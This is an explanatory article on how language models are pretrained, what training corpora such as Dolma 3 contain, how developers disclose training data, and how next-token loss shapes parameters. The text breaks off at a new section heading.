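# How language models are pretrained on human text, and what the "weight" of a concept means for what they treat as important

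## What is a language model, and what can the "weight" of a concept mean?

A language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Developers start with many random numbers and adjust them over trillions of examples, most of them human writing, until the program predicts well. They don't write rules of grammar or lists of facts into it. To produce text, the program picks one of the likelier continuations, adds it to the text and predicts again.

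People often describe the result in terms of weight. A concept such as justice turns up everywhere in human writing, so it gains weight in the model, and the model therefore treats it as important. Judging that description takes a little vocabulary, partly because engineers use the word "weight" for several different quantities. A six-word sentence can carry most of it: *The court found the sentence unjust.*

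### Tokens, parameters and activations

A model reads and predicts tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It might split the example into eight tokens: "The", "court", "found", "the", "sentence", "un", "just" and the full stop. The splits depend on the model's fixed vocabulary, which is based on common strings of letters and has little to do with meaning, so "sentence" is the same token in a court report and in a grammar book. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, has also built language models that work on bytes, the small units in which computers store characters.

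The corpus is the collection of text developers use to train the model. The example may appear in it as part of a news report or a novel. During training, the model receives "The court found the" and assigns probabilities to "defendant", "evidence", "sentence" and thousands of other tokens. Training then adjusts the model slightly to make the actual next token a little more likely. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sums up this cycle in its introductory explainer as guessing, checking and updating.

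Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A small research model has tens of millions of them, and the largest models have trillions. They stay fixed after training, whatever text the model processes. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each text it processes. The plain-language *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, compares parameters to program code. By that comparison, activations are the values the code produces for one input.

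The model first looks up a starting list of numbers for each token. A series of layers then processes these lists, each multiplying them by parameters and passing the results on. The starting list for "sentence" is the same in every text, but if "court" came earlier, the layers mix information from it into the list for "sentence". After a few layers, that list can fit the meaning "prison term" better than "string of words".

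Such lists work like coordinates, so some lie nearer to each other than others. In CSET's example, the starting list for "raccoon" should lie closer to the one for "rabbit" than to the one for "table" or "justice". One can also look for a direction, a pattern in the activations along which a concept or distinction shows up as a larger or smaller number. If the activations at some point are *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on, and the direction is *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on, that number is the sum *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + … . *Three Ideas and a Black Box* (Henry, 2026) describes a simple way to find a direction. For injustice, one would run many passages like the example through the model, along with matching passages in which the court found the sentence fair, then average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. The idea that models store concepts as directions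 is a widely used hypothesis. Henry explains that, in the usual account, a model also has more concepts to represent than its lists have numbers, so the concepts have to share the same space.

### From base model to assistant

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model predicts the next token of a huge mixed corpus, where the line about the court is one among billions. Midtraining keeps the same kind of objective but uses a smaller body of selected text, perhaps a law textbook or worked questions and answers about appeals. In post-training, developers train the model on example answers, preferences between answers or rewards. The line might now appear in a user's question, and the developers might reward an answer that explains the grounds on which an appeal court can overturn a sentence.

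A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained. It continues text, so it may follow "Was the sentence unjust?" with an answer or with three more exam questions, since both kinds of continuation occur in the corpus. CSET adds that a base model does not reliably follow instructions and reproduces whatever its internet text contained, including hate speech.

The middle stage has the least settled name. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the word "midtraining" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the word still had no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than the first and more than the second. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it more narrowly as further training on a smaller, higher-quality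 mixture of data, with adjustments to the model that shrink as the stage goes on.

The best-documented example of how training is divided between stages is Olmo 3, a family of models from Ai2, which published the data and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and another 50 to 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 97 per cent of the tokens. The gap is smaller in calendar time. For the larger of the two Olmo 3 sizes, everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. Other developers divide training differently. SmolLM3, a small open model, had 8 trillion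 tokens of pretraining followed by 3.2 trillion of midtraining. Token counts also don't measure how much each stage changes the model's behaviour.

### What "weight" can refer to

In engineering, a "weight" is usually a parameter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains it as the strength of a connection between two of the network's processing nodes. Strictly, weights are most of the parameters but not all of them. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress, also lists biases and other trainable values. "Parameter" is the safer word because it doesn't suggest importance.

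No single parameter in a language model stands for justice and grows as the word recurs. For example, a first-layer parameter that multiplies the twelfth number in each activation list takes part in processing "court", "unjust" and "banana" alike, because the list at each word has a twelfth number. The table of starting lists comes closest to an exception, since it holds a row of parameters for each token. But each row belongs to a string of letters, so the row for "Justice" serves the Justice Department and Mr Justice Smith as well as the virtue. A passage about a fair trial can also be about justice throughout without the model using that row to read any of its words.

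Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give a more exact picture by studying a model with 67 million parameters. The parameters as a whole have no obvious division into parts, so the team rewrote the model's 24 main grids of parameters as sums of simpler patterns, each of which runs across a whole grid. A single parameter *w* is then a sum, *w* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + *u*₃*v*₃ + …, with one product for each pattern that passes through its place in the grid. The model uses about 10,000 patterns overall and needs about 205 of them for an average token. The jobs the team traces in detail are modest, such as closing a bracket or choosing a gendered pronoun. The breakdown is also approximate. With only the needed patterns switched on, the rebuilt model predicts about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. Still, if small jobs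 like these are spread over whole grids, a concept as broad as justice is very unlikely to be stored in a single parameter. A character in Leiter's comic dialogue *They're Made Out of Weights* (2026) makes much the same point, complaining that a model's knowledge is "smeared across all eighty layers".

An attention weight, by contrast, measures how much one token draws on another while the model processes a text. When the model processes "sentence" in the example, one of its attention calculations might put 0.6 on "court" and divide the remaining 0.4 among "The", "found", "the" and "sentence" itself. The weights in each calculation add up to one. The model computes them afresh for every text and runs many such calculations in parallel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes attention as helping to determine "which words in a sentence are most important for understanding its meaning".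 That description is reasonable, but it also shows how the senses get mixed. "Court" is important here for working out what "sentence" means, but a high attention weight on it does not show whether the model favours courts. Some models also have layers without attention weights. Olmo Hybrid (Ai2, 2026), for example, combines attention with recurrent layers that do not use them.

Developers also talk about giving a source more weight in training, by which they mean increasing its data share. This is the proportion of training tokens that come from one kind of source, counting repeats. Suppose court reports make up 2 billion of the 100 billion tokens in a collection, a share of 2 per cent. If the developers show the model those reports three times and everything else once, the share rises to 6 billion out of 104 billion, or nearly 6 per cent. Repeating a source in this way is called upsampling.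 Ettinger and colleagues call the raw collection a pool and the text actually used, including repeats, a mix. Data share describes sources, though, and the same concept can appear in many of them. Justice comes up in court reports, but also in sermons, novels and arguments about football referees.

The strength of a learned association is closer to what most people mean by the "weight" of a concept, and it shows in the model's predictions. If "unjust" is far more probable after "The court found the sentence" than after "The baker found the oven", the model has learned to link courts with injustice, and the size of the difference measures the strength of that link. This number describes the behaviour of the whole model, because very many parameters contribute to it, and it changes with the wording of the test.

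The last sense is the ordinary one, in which a consideration has weight because it ought to count in a decision. A concept can have a large weight in the other senses, which are numerical, without having weight in this one. *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) accuses research into the insides of models of treating statistical artifacts as concrete things. Whether or not that is fair to the whole field, the warning applies to the phrase "the weight of justice", which sounds like a quantity but doesn't refer to one until somebody specifies a measurement.

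### The claim, and three senses of "important"

In its strongest form, the popular account is that a language model treats as important what people treat as important, because it learns from what they write. People write about what matters to them, so a corpus of trillions of tokens is partly a record of human concerns. To predict that text, a model has to learn which subjects people keep returning to and what they connect with what. Justice, for example, appears often and is linked to courts, wages, war, family quarrels and God. Each link gives training more occasions to adjust parameters in ways that bear on justice, so the concept gains weight in the model. The argument needs these links because frequency alone would give the most weight to words like "the".

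Published work supports parts of this description. *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, a journal article on political ideas in language models, argues that the patterns these models learn are closer to a rough model of how people relate concepts than to a table of word frequencies. SciTechDaily reported on research covering 55 topics, such as love versus money, in which people's attitudes matched the associations in their language. This only partly supports the premise, because an association can show whether people like something without showing how much they care about it. A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute goes further, concluding that systems trained on language "develop a natural understanding of fairness". Whether a system that holds fairness only as numbers can understand it is a philosophical dispute, but most of the popular description can be tested without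 settling it.

The trouble lies in the phrase "treats as important", which covers at least three things that one can measure separately.

A model that has learned a concept well predicts text about it accurately, answers questions about it and recognises it under other names. In the court example, one would check whether the model can explain what makes a sentence unjust, even when the question doesn't use the word "unjust".

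Salience is how readily a model selects a piece of information as a main point. If we ask a model for a fifteen-word summary of a long article about the case, which covers the judge's career, the cost of the hearing and the finding of injustice, the information it includes is salient.

Preference is what the model favours when outcomes or values conflict. Suppose reopening a court case would free a prisoner who received an unjust sentence, but would expose a witness the court had promised to keep secret. A model that recommends reopening the case has put justice ahead of the promise, at least in this example and with this wording.

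A concept can have a lot of weight in one of these senses and little in another. A model might be able to state the rules on court fees in great detail, yet leave them out of every summary and never decide a hard case by them. It might also favour some value in conflicts because post-training rewarded it for doing so, although the corpus seldom mentions that value. Frequent, well-connected text may therefore have a strong effect on learning, a weaker one on salience and a different one on preference, so each effect needs its own evidence.

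## What text are models pretrained on, and how much does each kind count?

Developers throw away most of the text they collect and repeat part of what is left before a model learns from it, so a corpus is a heavily altered version of the record of what people care about that the popular account takes it to be. Ettinger and colleagues documented this process for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, and it is still the best case to follow. *SwaFlow*, published in November 2026, uses Dolma 3 to train a family of experimental models, and Ai2 announced no successor to the corpus that autumn.

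### From crawl to training batch

Suppose a local newspaper reports on its website that a court found a sentence unjust. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies public web pages, saves the report. The Olmo team downloads it as part of 104 Common Crawl collections, which run to the end of 2024 and hold 252.6 billion documents. Software then removes the page's layout code and keeps the text.

The team then applies some crude rules. It drops pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, as well as texts that are very short or very long, or that have too many symbols, too few letters or too much repetition. A small program guesses the language of each document, and the team keeps only the documents it labels English, so even a good report in Welsh would be removed. Together the rules remove 84.6 per cent of the documents and leave about 39 billion.

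The team then removes copies. Exact copies make up 67 per cent of the remaining documents. Once those are gone, near-copies, such as the same report on two newspapers' sites with different headers, make up 23 per cent of the rest. From each group of near-copies, the team keeps the version Common Crawl saved last. It also cuts strings of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words) that recur across documents, leaving at least one occurrence of each. About 9.7 billion documents remain, less than 4 per cent of the original number.

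Removing duplicates matters for the idea that frequent concepts gain weight. If a thousand sites copy the report about the unjust sentence, that suggests people care about the story, yet the cleaned collection contains it about once. A page with ten visitors is also included on the same terms as one with ten million. So the frequency of a concept in such a corpus mostly reflects how many different texts mention it. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that frequent copying is a weak sign of quality, but they deliberately discard that information so that they can choose which texts to repeat.

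They make that decision by sorting the web pages into 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology, and splitting each topic into 20 quality tiers. The court report might be in the twelfth tier of politics. Its topic and tier determine whether it appears in the training data once, several times or not at all.

The last step is the training batch, the set of text the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a newer model that a German consortium trained on roughly 27 trillion tokens. The developers built the corpus mostly from collections that others had already filtered, so it is less useful for tracing a page from the start, but they published figures for every source. In the main stages of training, each batch holds 3,072 stretches of 8,192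 tokens, about 25 million in all. The developers spread each source evenly across the batches, so if German makes up 7.2 per cent of the data, a typical batch contains about 1.8 million German tokens.

### How mixing and repetition change the shares

The table compares the filtered Dolma 3 pool with the mix that Ettinger and colleagues trained on. The pool shares are calculated from their token counts.

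| Source | Tokens in pool | Share of pool | Tokens in mix | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 billion | 0.4% | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Research papers with typeset formulas | 21.4 billion | 0.2% | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
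| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

Code more than quadruples its share, because training goes through the code collection three times on average. Wikipedia supplies about one token in 2,400. The percentages depend slightly on the vocabulary used to split the text into tokens. *SwaFlow* uses a different vocabulary on the same corpus and reports that code makes up 8.2 per cent.

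The Olmo team chose these shares based on predicted benchmark performance, not by asking what matters to people. It trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixtures of the sources and topics, and measured how well each one predicted the right answers to benchmark questions. It then fitted a statistical model that estimates scores from shares and chose the mixture with the best predicted average. No source could repeat more than about four to seven times.

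The resulting mix has a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. To test it, the team trained billion-parameter models and measured how well they predicted the right answers, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The new mix lowered the average by 0.056, although 13 of the 54 tasks got slightly worse. When the team emphasized question answering, mathematics or coding more in the tests, the best mix shifted towards that skill. The share given to a topic such as politics therefore depends more on how useful it is for the developers' chosen tests than on its place in human life.

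Upsampling can turn a small source into a substantial one. If a source has 1 per cent of the raw tokens and the model sees it five times and everything else once, its share becomes 5/(5 + 99), or 4.8 per cent. In general, a source with raw share *s* that the model sees *r* times ends up with

*rs* / (1 − *s* + *rs*).

Developers can raise a source's share of the training text from 1 per cent to 9.2 per cent (5/54.5) by including it five times and discarding half of the other text.

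In practice, developers repeat several sources at once, so a source's final share is its raw share multiplied by the number of times it is used and divided by the average for all tokens. Droste and colleagues describe a collection of machine-written science and reasoning texts that held about 1.7 per cent of the raw tokens in the first phase of training. The developers used it five times, while the average token appeared 1.4 times, so its share rose to 5.9 per cent. They also listed 2.2 trillion tokens of web text that a quality filter had graded as medium, but used none of it.

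### Whose writing a quality filter favours

Developers build a quality filter from examples rather than from a definition of good writing. They give a simple classifier one set of texts as good examples and another as ordinary ones, and it learns which words and phrases separate them. It then scores every other document by its resemblance to the good examples.

For Dolma 3, the good examples came from four collections. OpenHermes-2.5 consists mostly of instructions and answers written by AI models, and UltraChat consists mostly of conversations they generated. WildChat holds real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The ordinary examples were a 30-gigabyte sample of filtered web pages. A high score therefore means roughly that a page reads like a clear answer to a question. An article explaining how appeals work has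 a good chance of scoring high. A newspaper's account of one appeal, with its quotations and local names, probably has a worse chance, and a sermon on justice might do worse still.

In one of the schedules Ettinger and colleagues show, the bottom 40 per cent of pages are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. The older Olmo 2 used a stricter cut. According to *OLMo-Detect*, its developers kept only the top tenth of web pages that had already passed the crude rules and the removal of copies. Dolma 3 ranks pages within each topic, so the filter alone can't remove a low-scoring topic from the corpus. It has more influence over whose writing about politics is included than over how much of the corpus is about politics.

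There is good evidence that such filters help by the developers' own measure, which is how well the models perform. When the Olmo team selected 250 billion tokens from a trillion, it got better results by repeating the top 5 per cent and filling the rest with single copies of lower-ranked text than by using the top quarter once. The experiment did not test whose pages the filter removes, for instance whether people who write in a regional dialect lose a larger share of their text than lawyers do. Outsiders could check this, because Ai2 released both the classifier and the pool of documents.

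Developers also choose how much text to include in each language. Droste and colleagues started from a recipe in which all languages other than English made up 5 per cent of the training data. They raised German alone to 7.2 per cent in the first phase of training and 15.3 per cent in the second. They found much less good text in German than in English, so they trained on the top tenth of one German web collection 8.4 times and added machine translations of English pages. Some of the extra German therefore repeats what English-speaking authors wrote, which may affect the moral views a model picks up.

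Some of the text is written by AI models. About 23 per cent of the text in the first phase of Soofi S's pretraining comes from three collections of web text that AI models had rephrased or turned into questions and answers. The subject matter still comes from human writing, but the models produced the wording, and the developers chose which pages to rewrite.

### Social text

People argue most openly about what is fair in forum threads, comments and posts, so the share of this writing matters to the popular account. Dolma 3's published totals don't list it separately, and some of it is counted among the web pages.

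*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) gives an explicit figure for a mix of about 60 billion tokens used to train small experimental models. Reddit supplied 11.9 per cent of the mix, about twice as much as Wikipedia. This shows that developers can choose a share this high, but not what share commercial models use. In Olmo 3, Reddit has a clearer role in midtraining than in pretraining. The team converted Reddit posts into question-and-answer "flashcards", which make up 5.9 per cent of the midtraining tokens. This conversion can turn an argument about a landlord into a question about tenancy law, and remove the anger that showed why the argument mattered to people.

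Privacy policies and user agreements set out what a company may do with people's text, but they don't establish which text it used to train a particular commercial model. The best public document for that is now the summary of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models.

AI companies get some forum text through licences. Reddit agreed in 2024 to license its posts to Google and OpenAI. In 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had scraped users' comments to train Claude. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin report in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that Anthropic's public summary of its training content gave no information about the sites the company had scraped. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists "community and general-interest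 sites" among the main sources its crawler visited, but names none of them.

Platforms that also build models can get permission from their own users. Google's privacy policy, in the copy kept by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, allows the company to train AI models on publicly available information. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU to probe Google's use of content for AI* reports that creators who upload videos to YouTube must also let Google use their data for purposes including training generative AI, and that the European Commission is investigating the practice. Google's permission to use a public video doesn't show that a particular Gemini model was trained on it.

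xAI, whose sister platform is the social network X, has gone a step further for one model. As Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, reports, the company declared that Grok 4.5 used all six categories of source in the European form. One of the six is user data. That category covers both conversations with a model and data from a provider's other services, so the declaration alone doesn't establish how many public posts went in, or whether any did.

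### Private text

Private text reaches developers by several routes, and the people who wrote it have very different degrees of control over each.

Licensed archives are the most orderly source of text. Soofi S used a commercial collection of 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade publications, dated 2010 to 2025. The collection made up 1.3 per cent of the first training phase. The developers disclosed this share, though they cannot republish the articles. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), its European filing for Claude Opus 5, reports commercial licences for text and images but does not name the owners. On licensing, OpenAI answered "other" rather than yes or no for GPT-6 Astra, and explained that its partnerships may include access to non-public archives.

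Printed books are harder to trace. Anthropic discloses that part of the data for Claude Opus 5 comes from "acquired physical texts". This is consistent with books the company bought and scanned, but the filing does not specify how many texts there were, what they were or how Anthropic digitised them. Books made up 8.1 per cent of the research mix that drew heavily on Reddit. The missing number for Claude matters for any idea of justice that draws more on novels and philosophy than on websites.

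Training data can also include people's private conversations with chatbots. Anthropic's privacy policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, allows the company to train on what users type and what the model answers unless users opt out. The company confirms that it used data from interactions with its models and services to train Claude Opus 5. It says it may use chats and coding sessions if users send feedback or otherwise allow it, and may also use data from employees' work with internal versions.

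OpenAI is less definite about its use of conversations. It reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra on data from its other services, but not on interactions with the model itself, which was new when the company filed. It explains that it "may use" interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to people's privacy settings. Neither company separates pretraining from later stages here, so a conversation could have helped shape the model's manners in post-training without being part of its pretraining corpus.

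Public web crawls are the least controlled route for personal information to enter training data. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still appear in an old court notice or on a club's membership list. Ettinger and colleagues used one model to check the first page of each academic PDF for government identity numbers, login details or sensitive facts about a named person, and another to identify the type of document. They then considered whether that type was meant for the public, so a conference paper with an author's name and employer could stay, but a bank statement with the same details was removed. This step removed 4.9 per cent of the PDFs that remained at that stage. OpenAI reports only that it uses "advanced data filtering processes" to reduce personal information, and doesn't give a figure for how much remains.

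### What the laboratories disclose

Disclosure has improved a lot in a year. The European duty took effect for new models in August 2025, but as late as that December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported no meaningful summaries for the new models from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had recorded 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one but for which the Dublin lab could find none.

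Developers have filed more summaries, but without much detail. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 received a C and a D+. Open developers did much better. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, received an A and an A+.

The form itself explains some of this. The European Commission presents it as a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), and its *General FAQ* adds that the required detail varies by source to protect trade secrets. For text, the form offers three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 are all in the top band. The middle band is wide enough that it would include both Olmo 3 and a model trained on a thousandth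 as much text. The form has no field for each source's share of training or for how many times its text was repeated.

Companies also omit information requested on the form, such as the most relevant domains crawled. AIAL found in August that no provider had named specific websites. In its summary for Gemini 3 Pro, Google (2026) describes publicly available websites "across educational, government, legal, and research sectors". Most companies say they use Common Crawl but don't identify the version, so nobody can look up which pages were in it.

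California's training-data law requires developers to disclose the sources and owners of datasets and the number and types of data points they contain, as Johnston notes in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* But the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic also gave only broad descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

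For the most widely used models, the public knows the kinds of sources and a lower bound on the amount of text, but not what fraction came from forums, books, news or other models' output, which pages the quality filters dropped, or how often the remaining pages were repeated. Testing whether a concept's frequency in the corpus affects what a model learns therefore requires open models such as Olmo 3, where that frequency can be counted.

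## How does predicting the next token turn text into parameters?

Once developers have fixed the mix of text, pretraining repeats the cycle of guessing, checking and updating, once for each batch. Soofi S went through it roughly a million times. For example, suppose a page in the corpus contains "the court must do justice", and the model has processed everything up to "do".

### From tokens to probabilities

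Let *h*ᵢ be the starting list of numbers for the token at position *i*. An attention layer compares the tokens with one another. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, write this comparison in a compact form, as a match score between token *i* and an earlier token *j*:

*a*ᵢⱼ = *h*ᵢ *W* *h*ⱼ + *P*(*i* − *j*)

The first term multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and by a parameter from the grid *W*, then adds up the results. The second is a parameter that depends only on how far apart the tokens are. Suppose the scores at "do" come out as 0 for "the", 2 for "court", 1 for "must" and 1 for "do" itself. A function named softmax turns them into positive fractions that add up to one:

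*α*ⱼ = exp(*a*ⱼ) / [exp(*a*₁) + exp(*a*₂) + exp(*a*₃) + exp(*a*₄)]

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718… raised to the power *x*. The results are about 0.07, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.20, and these are the attention weights. The layer passes each token's list through a second grid, *V*, mixes the results in those proportions and adds the mixture to the list at "do":

new *h* = *h* + *α*₁*h*₁*V* + *α*₂*h*₂*V* + *α*₃*h*₃*V* + *α*₄*h*₄*V*

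More than half of what the layer adds at "do" now comes from "court". A feed-forward layer then processes each list separately:

new *h* = *h* + *f*(*hA*)*B*

*A* and *B* are two more grids, and *f* is a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without that rule, the two multiplications would collapse into one. With it, the layer can respond to combinations, for instance to "court" and "must do" together but to neither alone. Large models alternate the two kinds of layer dozens of times. Finally, the model multiplies the last list at "do" by an output grid, which gives one score *s*ⱼ for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

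*p*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*ₖ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

### The loss and the push

To keep the numbers small, suppose the vocabulary has only four candidates for the next token: "justice", "nothing", "more" and "better". Before training, the model has no reason to favour any of them, so each has a probability of 0.25. The true next token is "justice". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

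*L* = −ln *p*(true token) = −ln 0.25 = 1.386

In *How a model got its weights*, Trott calls the same quantity surprisal. A probability of 0.9 would have given a loss of only 0.105, and a probability of 1 would have given a loss of zero.

The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each score. For softmax and this loss, the slope is *p*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ, where *y*ⱼ is 1 for the true token and 0 for the others. To lower the loss, training moves against the slope, so the push on each score is *y*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ. The score of "justice" gets a push of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each of the others gets −0.25.

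If we apply one step of size 1 directly to the scores, "justice" goes from 0 to 0.75 and the others fall to −0.25. Softmax then gives "justice" a probability of 2.117 / (2.117 + 3 × 0.779), or about 0.475. Repeating the same example gives these results:

| Steps taken | Probability of "justice" | Loss | Next push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.744 | 0.525 |
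| 2 | 0.646 | 0.437 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.745 | 0.294 | 0.255 |
| 8 | 0.901 | 0.104 | 0.099 |

The first repetition of identical text adds 22 percentage points to the probability, and the eighth adds about one and a half, because the push shrinks as the probability rises. At a probability of 0.9, the push is 0.1.

Real training can't change the scores directly, because the model computes them afresh each time. It changes the parameters that produced them:

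new *w* = *w* − *η* × (slope of *L* for *w*)

The step size *η* is usually a small fraction. In the output grid, the parameter that links the *k*th number in the final list, *h*ₖ, to "justice" changes by *η*(1 − *p*)*h*ₖ. If *η* is 0.01, *p* is 0.25 and *h*ₖ is 2, the parameter rises by 0.01 × 0.75 × 2 = 0.015. For parameters in earlier layers, the software uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the scores one layer at a time, multiplying slopes. Teaching slides from UT Austin credit the method to a 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, and describe it as a way to find how much of the error is due to each parameter.

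The software averages these slopes over the whole batch before it changes anything. For a text of *N* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the full loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens)

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that developers put a special marker at the start of a document so that the model has something from which to predict the first token.

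### Why the best prediction copies the corpus

If "justice" always followed "the court must do", further training steps would bring its probability ever closer to 1. Suppose instead that it follows 70 per cent of the time. When the model's probability for "justice" is 0.7, seven in every ten occurrences of the phrase push the word's score up by 0.3 each, and the other three push it down by 0.7 each. The upward and downward pushes each total 2.1, so they cancel and the probability stays at 0.7.

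The average loss leads to the same answer. If we lump the other candidates together, it is

−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The average loss is 0.693 at a predicted probability of 0.5, 0.611 at 0.7 and 0.765 at 0.9. At a probability of 1, a single exception would make the loss infinite. In general, if token *j* follows a context with frequency *q*ⱼ and the model gives it probability *p*ⱼ, the average loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ *q*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ. It is lowest when every *p*ⱼ equals *q*ⱼ. The remaining loss of 0.611 in the example comes from real variation in how people finish the phrase.

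*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) expresses the loss for an entire corpus as a sum of cross-entropies, one for each distinct context, multiplied by how often that context occurs. How often people write "the court must do" therefore determines how much errors in predicting the next token count, and how often they follow it with "justice" determines the target probability for "justice". The target reflects what people write, so it would still be 0.7 if courts seldom did justice.

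Calibration is one test of how close trained models come to this ideal. Among the predictions to which a calibrated model gives 70 per cent, about 70 per cent come true. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining should produce calibrated models. If a model is 70 per cent confident on some set of questions but right only 60 per cent of the time, lowering its confidence to 60 per cent would reduce the loss (from 0.696 to 0.673, if each answer is counted as either right or wrong), and training is likely to make such an easy improvement. The researchers tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, sampling many answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first.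 Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated either.

A well-calibrated model can still be far from matching the corpus. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model giving every possible text the same probability would pass their calibration measure without containing any information about language. They add that a base model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its training distribution perfectly.

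### More than a table of counts

Perfect matching needs so much data because most contexts rarely recur. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 quintillion four-token sequences, roughly a million times the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining. Most are nonsense, but many sensible ones never appear either.

An older kind of language model, the *n*-gram model, is a table of counts. In Trott's example, it estimates the probability of "iguana" after "that" by dividing the number of times "that iguana" occurs by the number of times "that" occurs. If the corpus never contains "the tribunal must do", the model has no count for what comes next and has to use a shorter string, such as "must do".

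In a neural network, what training changes for one context carries over to similar ones. After the step on "the court must do", the change to the output grid alters the score of "justice" in any other context by

*η*(1 − *p*)(*h*₁*h*′₁ + *h*₂*h*′₂ + …)

where *h* is the final list in the court context and *h*′ the final list in the other one. Suppose the lists have only two numbers and the step size is 0.1. With a list of (1, 0.5), the court context itself gains 0.094. If "the tribunal must do" produces (0.9, 0.6), it gains 0.09, although the model has never seen those words together. If "the plumber must do" produces (−0.5, 1), it gains nothing. Changes in the earlier layers spread in a similar way.

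This only helps if "court" and "tribunal" have similar lists, and Im and colleagues show how training can produce such similarities. They studied a simplified model with attention layers only, in which each row and column of a grid stands for one token of the vocabulary. Early in training, they proved, every grid is close to a combination of a few tables of corpus statistics. One table records which token directly follows which. Another records which tokens are interchangeable, because similar tokens come before them. A third records which tokens tend to appear earlier in the same text. After *t* steps of size *η*, the entry in the output grid that links token *i* to token *j* is approximately

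*tη* [*P*(*i*)*P*(*j* | *i*) − *P*(*i*)/*M*]

*P*(*i*) is the frequency of token *i*, *P*(*j* | *i*) is how often *j* comes directly after *i*, and *M* is the vocabulary size. If "court" occurred twice as often and the same words followed it in the same proportions, its entries would double.

In this simplified setting, frequency and connection become weight almost literally, as the popular account suggests. But the entries link pairs of tokens, and the formula holds for the start of training. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. Its loss began at 8.00, the loss from guessing evenly among 3,000 words. After 100 passes through the data, the loss had fallen to 5.35, and all the grids still had a similarity above 0.7 to the predicted ones, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. The tables also made sense to a human reader.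 "Red" was linked to "truck" as a following word, "they" was interchangeable with "she", and "fish" shared contexts with "pond". In Pythia-1.4B, an open model trained on ordinary web text and books, the match was strong at first but weakened as training continued, starting in the earlier layers.

### What models learn first

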